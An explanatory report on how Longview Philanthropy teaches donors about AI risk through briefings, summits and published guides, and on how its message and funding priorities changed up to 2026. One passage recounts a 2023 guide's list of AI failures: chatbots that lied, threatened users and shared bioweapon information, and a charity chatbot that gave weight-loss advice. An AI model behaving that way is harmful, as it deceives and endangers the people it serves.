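# How Longview Philanthropy teaches donors about AI risk: briefings, events and published guides

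## Whom does Longview teach about AI risk, and how?

Longview Philanthropy is a non-profit organisation that advises very rich people, free of charge, on giving their money away. Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018, and Simran Dhaliwal is now its chief executive. Its home page, *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, lists three dangers that Longview wants donors to help reduce: advanced artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons and biological threats. Only AI and nuclear weapons have their own grantmaking programmes. The nuclear programme dates from December 2021, according to an older version of *Longview Philanthropy*, a profile on the EA Forum, an online discussion board. The AI programme is now the larger.

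A philanthropic adviser helps a client choose what to support, finds and checks organisations that could use the money, handles the paperwork and reports on results. A general adviser starts from the client. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Our Approach*, for instance, promises to get to know a donor's "history, traditions, goals, values and culture". Longview also tailors its service, but it has already decided which problems matter most. In Impala's database entry *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, its American arm gives its mission as moving "as much impact-adjusted money as possible" to people who work on catastrophic and existential risks. "Impact-adjusted" presumably means that a dollar counts for more when it goes to a project that does more good. Longview has also backed work outside its core areas, in global health and animal welfare, according to the newer version of EA Forum's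 *Longview Philanthropy*.

Much of this thinking comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), a news report on AI fortunes, describes the movement as favouring causes such as AI safety and global health. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety means technical and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Longview Philanthropy's *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a web page for donors, divides that work into finding out how to build systems that reliably pursue their users' goals and getting companies and governments to coordinate so that the solutions are widely used. Neglectedness is the argument that money does more good where few others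 are giving. For example, an extra million dollars may pay for a whole new team in a field with five funders but change little in a field with thousands.

Longview favours neglected causes, which often lack money because few rich people have thought about them. Many of its clients will therefore never have considered these causes, so Longview teaches them about the problems, which it calls donor education. In *Chief Partnerships Officer*, a notice for the job of running its advisory department, Longview told applicants that it measures success by the new funds it unlocks and directs to these problems. It distinguished this from ordinary fundraising because the money is meant for other organisations working on the risks. That distinction is fair, but donors should still know that the people teaching them hope they will make a grant.

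### From first contact to first grant

A wealthy donor who is new to AI risk can reach Longview Philanthropy by writing to it or through an introduction. On its AI page, Longview invited any major philanthropist who wanted to learn more to email Cargill. It has also told job applicants that some of its key donors had connected it to their own networks.

Longview's About page once described what happened next, under the label "sample donor experience". The donor began with an individual seminar and then met with experts. This learning period could last from days to months. Longview's staff then prepared grant recommendations for that donor, and afterwards handled due diligence (checking that a grantee is sound and can use the money) and reported on the results.

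Longview Philanthropy's current *About* page has no such sequence. Donors can now choose, according to their needs, from introductions to experts, "briefings on the risks we work on", and current grant opportunities with the reasoning behind them. The services look much the same. The EA Forum's profile of Longview lists detailed analysis, "expert-led learning series", residential summits and strategic planning, followed by recommendations, due diligence and an assessment of impact.

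Longview Philanthropy's *Account Manager, Advising* (2025), a job notice with a January 2026 deadline, gives the clearest picture of how Longview studies donors before teaching them. Account managers research a donor's interests, past giving, capacity to give and useful connections. They prepare short briefing materials for each meeting, record every contact within 48 hours, and tailor what they write to the donor's "preferences and motivations". Firms with rich clients commonly do the same, and it makes the teaching better. But two donors may hear rather different accounts of AI risk, and outsiders cannot compare them.

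A content team produces Longview's teaching material. Longview Philanthropy's *Head of Content*, an advertisement for the job of leading that team, lists overviews of each problem area, prospectuses for Longview's funds, presentations, grant recommendations and written donor education. The same person would help to pick speakers and topics for events, draw up agendas, and review speakers' presentations beforehand to see that they met Longview's goals. They would also help speakers present their ideas as clearly and compellingly as possible. Longview may therefore have already reviewed the talk that an outside expert gives at one of its events.

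Some of the people who teach Longview's donors also choose its grants. Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, a mid-2026 notice, lists donor advising as an optional part of a grantmaker's job. This involves discussing AI policy and particular recommendations with donors by email, by video call and at events. Donors get to talk to someone who knows the field and its applicants. The drawback is that the grantmaker already has a view about what the donor should fund.

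Outside experts supply the other half. The fullest example on record is a one-day "road show" on AI safety that Longview held in London for a single major philanthropist. Longview Philanthropy's *Head of Events*, a job notice from spring 2024, mentions the road show but does not say who the philanthropist was or whom he or she met. Longview Philanthropy's *Community*, its events page, includes one of the few outside accounts of a session, a comment from Martha Simmons of Forthlane Partners. Simmons called it a "learning session", contrasted it with ordinary informational webinars, and said that it had engaged all the participants. Longview selected the comment, and Simmons did not say what the session taught.

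Once donors have finished learning, they can make grants directly to organisations that Longview recommends, or pay into a Longview fund and let its grantmakers decide where the money goes. The main private fund for AI is the Frontier AI Fund, which opened in late 2024. Longview also helps with the logistics of grants and later reports on their results.

Longview's account managers work with two kinds of client, and the 2025 notice advertised for one manager for each. Traditional philanthropists give seven or eight figures a year and may care about several causes. Donors whom Longview calls "high-context" on AI safety are technical experts who already know what a language model is and why it might misbehave. They lack time and knowledge of which organisations need money, so conversations with them can go straight to the timing, scale and choice of grants.

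### Three tiers of donor

How much teaching a donor gets depends mainly on how much they give. The full service is for major donors, who give more than $1 million a year and may go on to give much more. In a 2025 EA Forum post, Longview Philanthropy said its core focus was educating and advising new major donors at roughly the level of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. The two organisations are close. Longview Philanthropy says three of its donors signed the pledge after it introduced them, and the pledge's relationship lead, Taryn Jensen, sits on its advisory board.

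In the same post, Longview opened a second tier for people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI work. These donors must "already understand the case for AI risk philanthropy". They get an introductory call with Dhaliwal or one of the AI grantmakers, a look at the team's top recommendations, and access to the Frontier AI Fund, which had by then raised $8.6 million. The call is for matching donors with grants. Longview wants to know where donors live and what industry they work in, because some projects can accept money only from people with a certain profile, some would benefit from a wider mix of donors, and some are unlikely to be funded in full by the largest funders. Longview argued that gaps like these can make a donation several times more valuable than the same sum from an existing funder.

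Longview doesn't usually teach $100,000 donors from the beginning, as it does larger donors. It has not explained why, but the reason is probably that months of seminars and meetings cost about the same for either kind of donor, and the larger one may give ten or a hundred times as much. But if someone can bring together enough interested people at the $100,000 level, Longview will host a session or a dinner for them, with a presentation on AI and time for questions.

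Smaller donors can give to the Emerging Challenges Fund, which takes donations of any size. In 2025 it received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, or about $700 each, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. These donors don't get a seminar, but they can read the fund's annual report, which Longview recommends to anyone who wants to understand its worldview. They also have access to the few guides and talks Longview has made public, including a 2023 report on AI and a TED talk by Cargill. Reports on the private funds go only to the people who paid into them, so larger donors learn more than smaller ones even after giving. Longview says that restricting these reports lets it use the private funds for riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects.

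The tiers may soon matter less than whether a donor needs persuading. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press). Many employees will be rich too, though most cannot sell or donate the bulk of their stock until the spring of 2027. Longview had already said, in the notice for account managers, that it expected many of its new major donors to work in the AI industry or own shares in it.

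*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, names Longview as one of several advisers in a good position to receive money from these donors. Another is Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which invites donors of more than $250,000 a year and pays part of Longview's costs. An engineer at an AI company hardly needs an introduction to AI, but may need to learn which risks to worry about or what money can do about them, because a technical background may be little help with either.

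### Who does the work

Longview's About page lists 35 staff. Alysha Glenn, the Chief Partnerships Officer, works with philanthropists herself and oversees advising, content and events. Hannah Waller manages content strategy and communications with donors, and Mariam Kvaratskhelia researches and writes about AI governance, biosecurity and nuclear policy. The clearest overlap between teaching donors and choosing what to fund is Koji Flynn-Do, who advises philanthropists on AI and also investigates grants. Michael Aird leads the ten people in AI grantmaking.

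Cargill, who was president for years, is now listed only as the founder, and Katie Hearsum is president. Nobody on the page now has "events" in their title, although Longview had an events director when it advertised Glenn's job and had looked for a head of events with at least five years' experience the year before. Longview may be running fewer events, using contractors, or just naming jobs differently.

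### Retreats, summits and group sessions

Longview talks more freely about its events than about the rest of its teaching. It has told applicants that it uses events to widen its network, educate donors and give them a community. The community matters more than it may seem to, because giving a million dollars to an unfamiliar field is easier for someone who has just spent two days with other people doing the same.

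The first AI event with a firm date took place in California in April 2024 and is listed as the AI Retreat on an earlier copy of Longview Philanthropy's *Community* page. Twenty philanthropists and heads of foundations met AI experts, heard talks by winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award (the highest honour in computer science), and watched demonstrations of new AI capabilities. This is probably the same event as the two-day residential retreat for 40 people in San Francisco mentioned in the job notice for a head of events. If so, there was about one expert, speaker or member of staff for every donor.

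In September of the same year, Longview and the Astralis Foundation held the Nordic AI Safety Summit in Stockholm, where guests stayed on site for two and a half days. Longview brought 25 philanthropists from the Nordic countries together with leaders and technical experts from non-profits and governments to discuss AI safety, governance and the need for Europe to act. The organisers also put on live demonstrations of deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio of real people) and of bioweapon design. Longview says only heads of state had seen these demonstrations before, but it doesn't describe them further.

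A demonstration, unlike a lecture, lets people who doubt that an AI system can do something watch it happen, which removes the doubt. It does not show how likely anyone is to misuse that ability or how much a grant would reduce that likelihood. The Stockholm programme included discussion of solutions, but Longview has not published what anyone said.

Several dozen very rich donors, advisers and foundation heads attended the two summits in 2024. Longview Philanthropy estimated that together they could afford to give hundreds of millions of dollars over the next few years, but this estimate doesn't show how much they actually gave.

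Longview then held two smaller sessions, one for a group of finance professionals in December 2024 and one for employees of a technology company in February 2025. Both were part of its lighter service for $100,000 donors. Longview's offer to run more of them suggests that each consisted of a presentation on AI followed by questions, perhaps over dinner. Longview wrote that both "went very well" but did not name the company or say how many people came.

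The latest summit on Longview's list, a closed two-day meeting in New Jersey in October 2025, was about nuclear weapons. It was for signatories of the Giving Pledge and philanthropists of similar means. Longview had disclosed the plan months earlier in a public job notice, though it described the information as confidential. The programme covered rivalry between the great powers, the decay of arms control and what Longview calls "AI-driven shifts in nuclear risk and stability". Some donors who came because of nuclear weapons may have had their first serious conversation about AI there.

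Longview's teaching before 2024 is harder to reconstruct. The job notice for a head of events lists two three-day retreats in Britain, each for 65 people, where philanthropists met communicators and subject experts, and a three-day retreat for 50 in upstate New York on truth-seeking media. It mixes past events with ones still in preparation and dates none of them. Two guests' comments seem to predate the 2024 summits, because the older copy of the events page lists both guests in previous jobs. Jade Leung, who called the logistics of one event a masterpiece, is now at the UK AI Security Institute but was listed at OpenAI. Duncan Cass-Beggs, now at a Canadian research centre, was listed at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The comments don't show how much of those early retreats was about AI.

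The events page lists no AI event for 2026 and no longer lists the California retreat. This is weak evidence that Longview has stopped holding them, because the page has never been a full calendar. It omits the London road show, the two group sessions, and the dinners Longview held in Los Angeles, Washington, London and San Francisco around the film *Oppenheimer*. In 2024 Longview expected its head of events to plan at least one large retreat a year and at least ten donor meetings or dinners, so most of its events would have been small and private even then. The About page still offers invitation-only gatherings. For nearly all of these events, Longview has not published the agendas, slides or guest lists.

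## What case for funding AI safety do its published guides and talks make?

Longview's public teaching material on AI takes about half an hour to read and watch. It consists of a web page of about 230 words called "Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", five pages of a 2023 report, and a short passage in a TED talk by Natalie Cargill. All three make much the same case: AI may soon do everything better than people, experts see a real chance of a terrible outcome, and hardly anyone is funding work to prevent it.

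### The talk and the report that followed

In her talk in Vancouver in April 2023, Cargill asked the audience to imagine that the richest 1 per cent of people gave away a tenth of their income each year, or 2.5 per cent of their wealth if that was more. Longview Philanthropy's *Longview TED Talk Factsheet* (2023) estimates that this would raise an extra $3.5 trillion in the first year. It divides the money among eleven causes, from extreme poverty to factory farming, with $1 billion going to AI safety.

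Cargill discussed AI in the talk, although TED's description leaves it out. Two machine-generated summaries, TwinMind's *How to Solve the World's Biggest Problems* and Video Highlight's page of the same title, include a passage on AI safety. According to TwinMind, Cargill said ten times as much AI safety funding would cost less than people spend on pet toys in a year. In both summaries, she calls for pressure on AI companies to slow down and perhaps stop. In its written versions, which are milder, Longview asks for governance that coordinates the leading companies and discourages them from cutting corners to win a race.

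Later that year, Moorhouse, Harris, Cargill and two colleagues turned the talk into a full report, *What if the 1% gave 10%?* They wrote that they had usually changed the talk's figures by a few percentage points. The AI budget grew by half, to $1.5 billion, because they raised their ceiling for current funding from $100 million a year to $150 million. They also dropped a line from the physicist Stephen Hawking that compared humanity to ants in the way of a hydroelectric project, and used chimpanzees instead.

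Cargill was also scheduled to give at least one public talk entirely about AI. The Institute of Art and Ideas advertised it in *AI Risk* for 7 May 2024, with audience questions afterwards. The talk was to cover the decade since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which warned that people might build AI they could not control, including what the pessimists had got right and what they had missed. Longview's written guides don't cover what the pessimists missed. Two weeks later Cargill appeared on The TED Interview, in an episode called *How to solve the world’s biggest problems with Natalie Cargill* (2024). The episode's description mentions poverty and pandemics but not AI.

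### From computing power to catastrophe

The 2023 report gives the fullest version of the argument, starting with computing power. Moorhouse and colleagues argue that AI has improved mainly because developers train it on more data with more powerful chips, and much less because of better software. They put the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at 1.5 million petaFLOPs and the figure for GPT-4, from 2023, at 21 billion. A petaFLOP is a million billion arithmetical operations. The increase is 14,000-fold in four years, or about elevenfold a year, which fits their claim that computing power has grown roughly tenfold every year since 2012.

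Tenfold annual growth fits those four years, but the rate over the whole period must be well below that. Eleven years of tenfold growth would multiply computing power by 100 billion. Dividing GPT-4's total by 100 billion gives about 0.2 petaFLOPs for the leading systems of 2012, which one gaming graphics card of the time could do in a few minutes. But researchers in 2012 ran two such cards for five or six days to train AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the boom.

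The authors then project that another decade of the same trend would give AI systems roughly the computing power of a human brain. They give no estimate for the brain, and the comparison is unclear because a brain's computing power is a speed, while a training total is an amount. But the argument requires only that more computing power keeps producing new abilities. AI researchers partly agree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked them how much slower progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each input. In their answers, cheaper computing mattered most and better algorithms were among the inputs that mattered least, but the differences were small enough for Grace and colleagues to doubt that computing dominates.

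Moorhouse and colleagues then cite a 2022 survey in which AI researchers expected machines to do virtually every task better and more cheaply than people before 2060. They also cite a review by Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends, which put the median date for transformative AI at about 2045, with a 25 per cent chance by 2030. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

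The chapter uses an analogy with chimpanzees to explain the risk. Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, yet humans largely decide what happens to them because humans are better at making plans and carrying them out. This is true even though most people bear chimpanzees no ill will. If AI systems came to plan and reason better than people, people could lose their say over their own future in much the same way. One can object that chimpanzees didn't design humans, whereas engineers design AI systems and can test and retrain them. The chapter acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, and the rest of it is in effect a reply to this objection, arguing that engineers do not yet know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend.

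As evidence, they list AI failures that had already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, held nearly 3,000 reports of harms and near misses. An American eating-disorders charity had shut down its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave weight-loss advice to people seeking help. Systems for criminal sentencing and making art had shown bias, and chatbots from leading companies had lied, threatened users and shared dangerous information about biological weapons.

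None of these failures is close to a catastrophe, and a biased sentencing tool has a different fault from a machine that pursues its own goals. The better point is that some of the failures surprised developers who had tested their systems extensively, so companies evidently release AI without knowing quite how it will behave. The authors also predict that more powerful systems will have new problems that existing methods cannot solve. They may be right, but Tessa is poor evidence for that prediction.

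Moorhouse and colleagues write that the people building AI systems think human-level AI is 14 per cent likely to turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". By comparison, they write, nobody would board an aeroplane with even a 1 per cent chance of crashing. They also cite a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, signed it.

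### Ten times a small number

After describing the danger, Moorhouse and colleagues turn to the shortage of money. They estimate that philanthropists give less than $150 million a year to AI safety and that only a few hundred researchers work on it. The $3.5 trillion plan budgets ten times the $150 million figure for AI safety. That $1.5 billion is about 0.04 per cent of the total and the smallest budget in the plan. The chapter on pandemics is the same length, but its budget is nearly 200 times as large.

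The guide builds its pandemic budget from priced items, such as protective respirators at $250 each. For AI it simply multiplies what donors already spend. This shows how little money the field gets, but not what ten times as much would buy or whether a few hundred researchers could spend it well. The AI budget also covers only one year. For nuclear weapons the guide proposes a permanent endowment that would earn an assumed 3 per cent a year above inflation. On the same assumption, $1.5 billion a year for AI safety would take an endowment of $50 billion.

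This matters less than it might seem, because the tenfold figure is part of a thought experiment. A donor deciding whether to give $1 million needs to know only whether the next million would do much good. Neglectedness is a reason to think it would, though the donor would also want to see specific projects.

The authors suggest five kinds:

- **Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities.** Their example is the Evals project at the Alignment Research Center, which tested versions of ChatGPT and Claude before release.
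- **Interpretability**, which means taking a trained system apart to find out how it reaches its answers. In 2023 most of this work was on small models.
- **Governance research**, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI's studies of how other hazardous industries assess risk and how governments could monitor sales of AI chips.
- **Training new researchers**, for instance through SERI MATS, a mentoring programme.
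- **Forecasting AI progress.** Here they recommend Epoch, whose review had supplied their own date of 2045.

A donor could quickly look up most of these organisations. The text has no information on how much money any of them needed, or how far a grant would lower the 14 per cent.

### Where the 14 per cent comes from

Longview uses the 14 per cent figure on its web page, in the factsheet and in the report. The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It got 738 replies, some of them partial, a response rate of 17 per cent. On its web page, Longview describes this as a survey "of over 4,000 researchers", which is the number of people contacted rather than the number who replied.

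A low response rate matters if worried people are more likely to reply, because self-selection can produce alarming averages. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, asked beforehand, put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 50.5 per cent on average. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey were less worried, and a quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

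AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

| Long-run effect | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 14% |

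The typical respondent gave the worst outcome a 5 per cent chance, and some very worried respondents pulled the mean up to 14 per cent. Taken together, respondents also thought a good result more likely than a bad one. Longview reports neither fact, though both were easy to find. AI Impacts included the median in its summary of results and, a month before Cargill's talk, published *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), which charts every answer.

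The mean is a reasonable way to combine many experts' estimates into one probability, and unlike the median, it reflects how worried the most worried people are. Nearly half of the respondents (48 per cent) gave the worst outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. The aeroplane comparison would also work with the median of 5 per cent, which is still five times the risk at which Moorhouse and colleagues think nobody would fly. But a donor who hears only "14 per cent" will think the respondents agreed more than they did.

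The aeroplane comparison has other problems. Airlines know how often aircraft crash, whereas the survey figure is an average of guesses about something that has never happened. A passenger can also stay at home and lose only a trip, but giving up advanced AI would mean giving up its benefits, and respondents on average gave an "extremely good" outcome a 24 per cent chance. The best reply is that most people have no say in whether advanced AI is built and will be exposed to the risk anyway. That is a good argument for making AI safer, which is the work Longview wants donors to fund.

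Longview's phrase "the people building these systems" is also imprecise. The respondents had published at machine-learning conferences, and many researchers who do so have never worked on a leading company's models. On its web page, Longview calls them "top AI researchers", which is more accurate. The Center for AI Safety's statement would have been a better source here because the heads of three leading AI companies signed it, although it contains no probability.

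Longview did not use another result from the same survey that bears more directly on a donor's decision. People who disagree about the chance of extinction can still agree that society should prioritise AI safety research more, and 69 per cent of respondents chose "more" or "much more" when asked, up from 49 per cent in 2016.

### How the forecasts have aged

AI Impacts and its collaborators repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023 with 2,778 researchers, nearly four times as many as in 2022. The estimates of risk barely changed. Respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The larger sample makes it unlikely that the 2022 figures were due to chance, though worried people may still be more likely to reply.

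Grace and colleagues found that researchers now gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey Longview had used. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although the two questions sound nearly the same. Wording also made a difference within the question about tasks. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put them 34 years away. Longview gave donors 2059 on its web page and "before 2060" in the report, and did not mention that different wording might have moved the date decades earlier or later.

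Longview's examples of impressive AI have dated quickly. In 2023 it pointed to AI's performance on undergraduate essays, the bar exam and the board game Diplomacy. By May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute's expert panel had expected AI to reach roughly that level by the end of 2026.

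Even so, the panel did not expect AI to be able to do all desk jobs soon. Its median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happened, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave a median date of 2047. Both medians are slightly later than the 2045 in Longview's report, and the experts' 25 per cent date is nine years later than the report's 2030, though the definitions differ.

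There is some evidence for the shorter timelines too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a group of forecasters, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median predictions for 2025 on tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate, though test scores a year ahead are much easier to forecast than AI's effects on the world. Longview's claim that AI might outperform people in most cognitive work within "a decade or two" has held up well.

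### A longer guide from Founders Pledge

For donors who want more detail, Founders Pledge has published a 140-page technical report on advanced AI, which is 28 times as long as Longview's chapter, along with a condensed version. Founders Pledge is a charity whose members are entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of their fortunes. The report's author, Tom Barnes, worked on AI policy in the British government in 2024 and came away thinking that governments were not prepared.

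The two organisations mostly agree about the problem. Both expect very capable AI within a couple of decades and think philanthropists should step in. Founders Pledge criticises companies and governments more strongly. Its announcement, *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, accuses AI companies of racing ahead without proper caution and warns that big technology firms could capture the governments meant to regulate them. Moorhouse and colleagues say only that safety work should not be left mostly to the companies.

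The larger difference is that Founders Pledge tells readers which organisations to fund. It sets out four priorities: making the world more resilient, improving governments' ability to act, coordinating the main players, and technical safety research. It matches these with four organisations it has evaluated and thinks should get more money: FAR AI, the Effective Institutions Project, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Institute for Law and AI. Longview also evaluates organisations, but it shares much of that work only with the donors it advises. Its web page on AI recommends no charity and ends with Cargill's email address.

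## How has the message to donors changed?

On its About page, Longview Philanthropy once offered donors "curated learning sessions on the principles of effective giving" and wrote about effects over millennia. It now offers "briefings on the risks we work on". Stored copies of the two versions overlap in date, so it is unclear when Longview made the change.

A donor who learns how to compare causes might end up preferring malaria nets, whereas a briefing on a particular risk starts with a cause Longview has already chosen. Longview has not published the contents of either kind of session, and the change may be mostly in the name.

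Longview also uses a shorter timescale on its home page, where in August 2026 it wrote of challenges that could transform the world "in the decades ahead, with lasting impact for centuries to come". The thinking behind the older wording remained on its grantmaking page. Longview argued there in April 2026 that, if people act wisely today, almost everyone who will ever live will belong to future generations, and it called those generations "the focus of our work". This is longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. In 2022 the EA Forum described Longview as "a longtermist grantmaking organization", but by January 2025 an editor had changed this to "an independent and expert-led philanthropic advisory".

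Longview seems to have changed which argument it presents first, while believing much the same things. The newer opening is easier to accept because people can want to avoid a catastrophe in their own lifetime without caring about the distant future. But the two arguments can favour different grants. Someone who counts only people alive today would consider a disaster that kills everyone slightly worse than one that kills 99 per cent, while a longtermist would consider it vastly worse because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed.

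The list of causes has also shrunk, though by less than the drop from eleven causes in Moorhouse and colleagues' 2023 budget to three risks on the 2026 home page suggests. That budget was a thought experiment, and Longview's own priorities were always narrower. In mid-2022, according to the EA Forum, they were existential risk reduction, global priorities research (academic work on which problems matter most) and reforming institutions on behalf of future generations. By late 2024, Longview gave its core priority as "safely navigating emerging technology", with AI at the top of the list.

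Longview gives different audiences different timescales for AI. On its April 2026 grantmaking page, it wrote that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all tasks in "the coming decades". Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed that July, told grant applicants that advances in the next five years could give enormous power to whoever controls the best systems. Both statements can be true, but a donor who reads "decades" may feel less need to give this year.

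Longview has made one small edit to its account of the 2024 Nordic summit. In April 2026, it listed leaders from "frontier AI labs", the companies building the most capable systems, among the people the philanthropists met there. In a copy from September, it mentions only leaders and technical experts from non-profits and governments. Longview has given no reason for the edit.

### From a small field to particular gaps

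In 2023 Longview's main reason for giving to AI safety was that the field was tiny, with less than $150 million a year from philanthropists. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as lukeprog wrote that Coefficient Giving alone expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in a year from its main backer's money. That is two thirds of the sum Moorhouse and colleagues had proposed.

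By 2025, Longview Philanthropy was instead telling donors who give $100,000 about projects that need money from someone other than the largest funders, where a new donor's gift could be worth several times as much as an existing donor's.

Suppose, for example, that a group that inspects AI companies protects its independence by taking no more than 75 per cent of its budget from any one funder. Smaller donors have given $200,000, so the largest funder can give at most $600,000, for a total budget of $800,000. If a new donor gives $100,000, the largest funder can add another $300,000, and the budget rises by $400,000 to $1.2 million. Without the new donor, the group could not have accepted another $100,000 from the largest funder.

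This gift could be worth at most four times its size, because the largest funder could have spent its extra $300,000 elsewhere. If the funder's next-best projects were 80 per cent as good, they lose the equivalent of $240,000, so the new gift is worth $160,000, or 1.6 times its size. If the money would otherwise have sat in an account, the multiple is closer to four. According to lukeprog, millions of dollars usually wait another year when Coefficient has too few grantmakers.

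Longview also applies the idea to small gifts. When it chooses grants for the public Emerging Challenges Fund, it considers whether a project would benefit from a wider range of funders.

Longview's argument fails when a funding gap has some other cause. In a comment on lukeprog's post, the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why they were still short if Coefficient had so much to spend. lukeprog gave several possible reasons without discussing particular groups. Some organisations want more funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer than Coefficient's. Longview's argument works for these. Others could do useful things with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's standard. An outside donor who fills a gap of this second kind is paying for work that an experienced funder considers worse value than its other options.

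Other groups have only recently found a use for more money, or are waiting for Coefficient to review them. A gift lets them act sooner, which could be valuable if AI is advancing quickly. But it is not worth several times its size if Coefficient would have given them the same money six months later.

More donors should also bring more opinions. Transformer reports that in October 2025 Coefficient admitted to having a concentrated share of AI safety funding and urged others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". A donor who simply follows Longview's recommendations may not do much of this. The grantee gains another funder, but the judgement comes from Longview, and Coefficient pays part of Longview's costs.

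### What the grantmakers now want to fund

Longview named two AI grantmakers in its 2025 offer. It had six going into 2026, and ten people now work in the programme. Several specialise, and Longview has also invited applications on particular subjects. The table compares the main themes with the five kinds of project in the 2023 guide.

| Theme in 2026 | What the money is for | Closest item in the 2023 guide |
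|---|---|---|
| AI security | Preventing the theft or sabotage of advanced AI systems, or their escape from their developers | None |
| Checks on computing power | Ways to verify how people use AI chips | Studies of how governments could monitor chip sales |
| Digital minds | Finding out whether AI systems could be sentient, and what to do about it | None |
| US AI policy | Research and advocacy on American AI policy | Governance research |
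| Concentration of power | Preventing a small group from using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else | None |

The older kinds of work continue. In 2025 the Emerging Challenges Fund paid for tests of AI systems' abilities and for training people to work in government. Nobody on the staff list specialises in interpretability, though the generalists may still fund it.

Some of the new themes follow from Longview's earlier argument that computing power was the main reason to expect rapid progress. If advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, governments can track it by tracking the chips. Longview's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million for work on devices that could enforce export controls, protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or check that countries are keeping to an agreement.

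Policy work has moved from research towards advocacy. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the organisations the fund supported in its first nine months worked on communications and advocacy as well as research. In its mid-2026 job notice, Longview called US AI policy "one of our main program priorities" and wanted grantmakers to build relationships "across the political spectrum". Donors who pay for advocacy are trying to change the law, and some will be less comfortable with that than with paying for studies.

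The chimpanzee analogy in Longview Philanthropy's 2023 guide was about machines that plan better than people and end up in charge. In its call for proposals on the concentration of power, Longview describes a different danger, which comes from the people giving orders to machines that may do exactly what they are told. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and judges, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over most of those jobs, far fewer people will be able to refuse. Longview asked for proposals focused tightly on this problem and excluded "adjacent issues" such as AI safety.

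The remedies for the two dangers can conflict. Strict central control over AI development might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but whoever held that control could abuse it. Longview warned applicants that tools for checking how companies train and run their models could also help a state control AI development.

Digital minds are even further from the 2023 case, because the potential victims include the AI systems. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on the subject warns that people might ignore the interests of systems that can suffer, or might grant moral status to systems that cannot, harming humans economically and psychologically.

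In the comments on Longview Philanthropy's post about its funds, one reader endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the Digital Sentience Fund, which Longview also offers to $100,000 donors. The reader expected the Digital Sentience Fund to support miscellaneous research, and thought it should instead start from the goal of preventing an AI takeover or improving the far future and work backwards. The fund's manager replied that the goal was to improve the far future, with less weight on preventing a takeover, and that broad research was one of the best ways to do this. Another reader argued that society would decide how to treat digital minds through politics, so a respected community of researchers should exist before then.

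Longview still argues that AI risk work is neglected, but it now makes this argument about specific parts of the field. In its call for proposals, it wrote that the concentration of power may be among "the most important and neglected problems of our time". This claim is more useful than the one it made in 2023, because a donor can check how many people work on a narrow subject. It also goes out of date faster, since one large grant can change how neglected the subject is.

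### Donors from inside the industry

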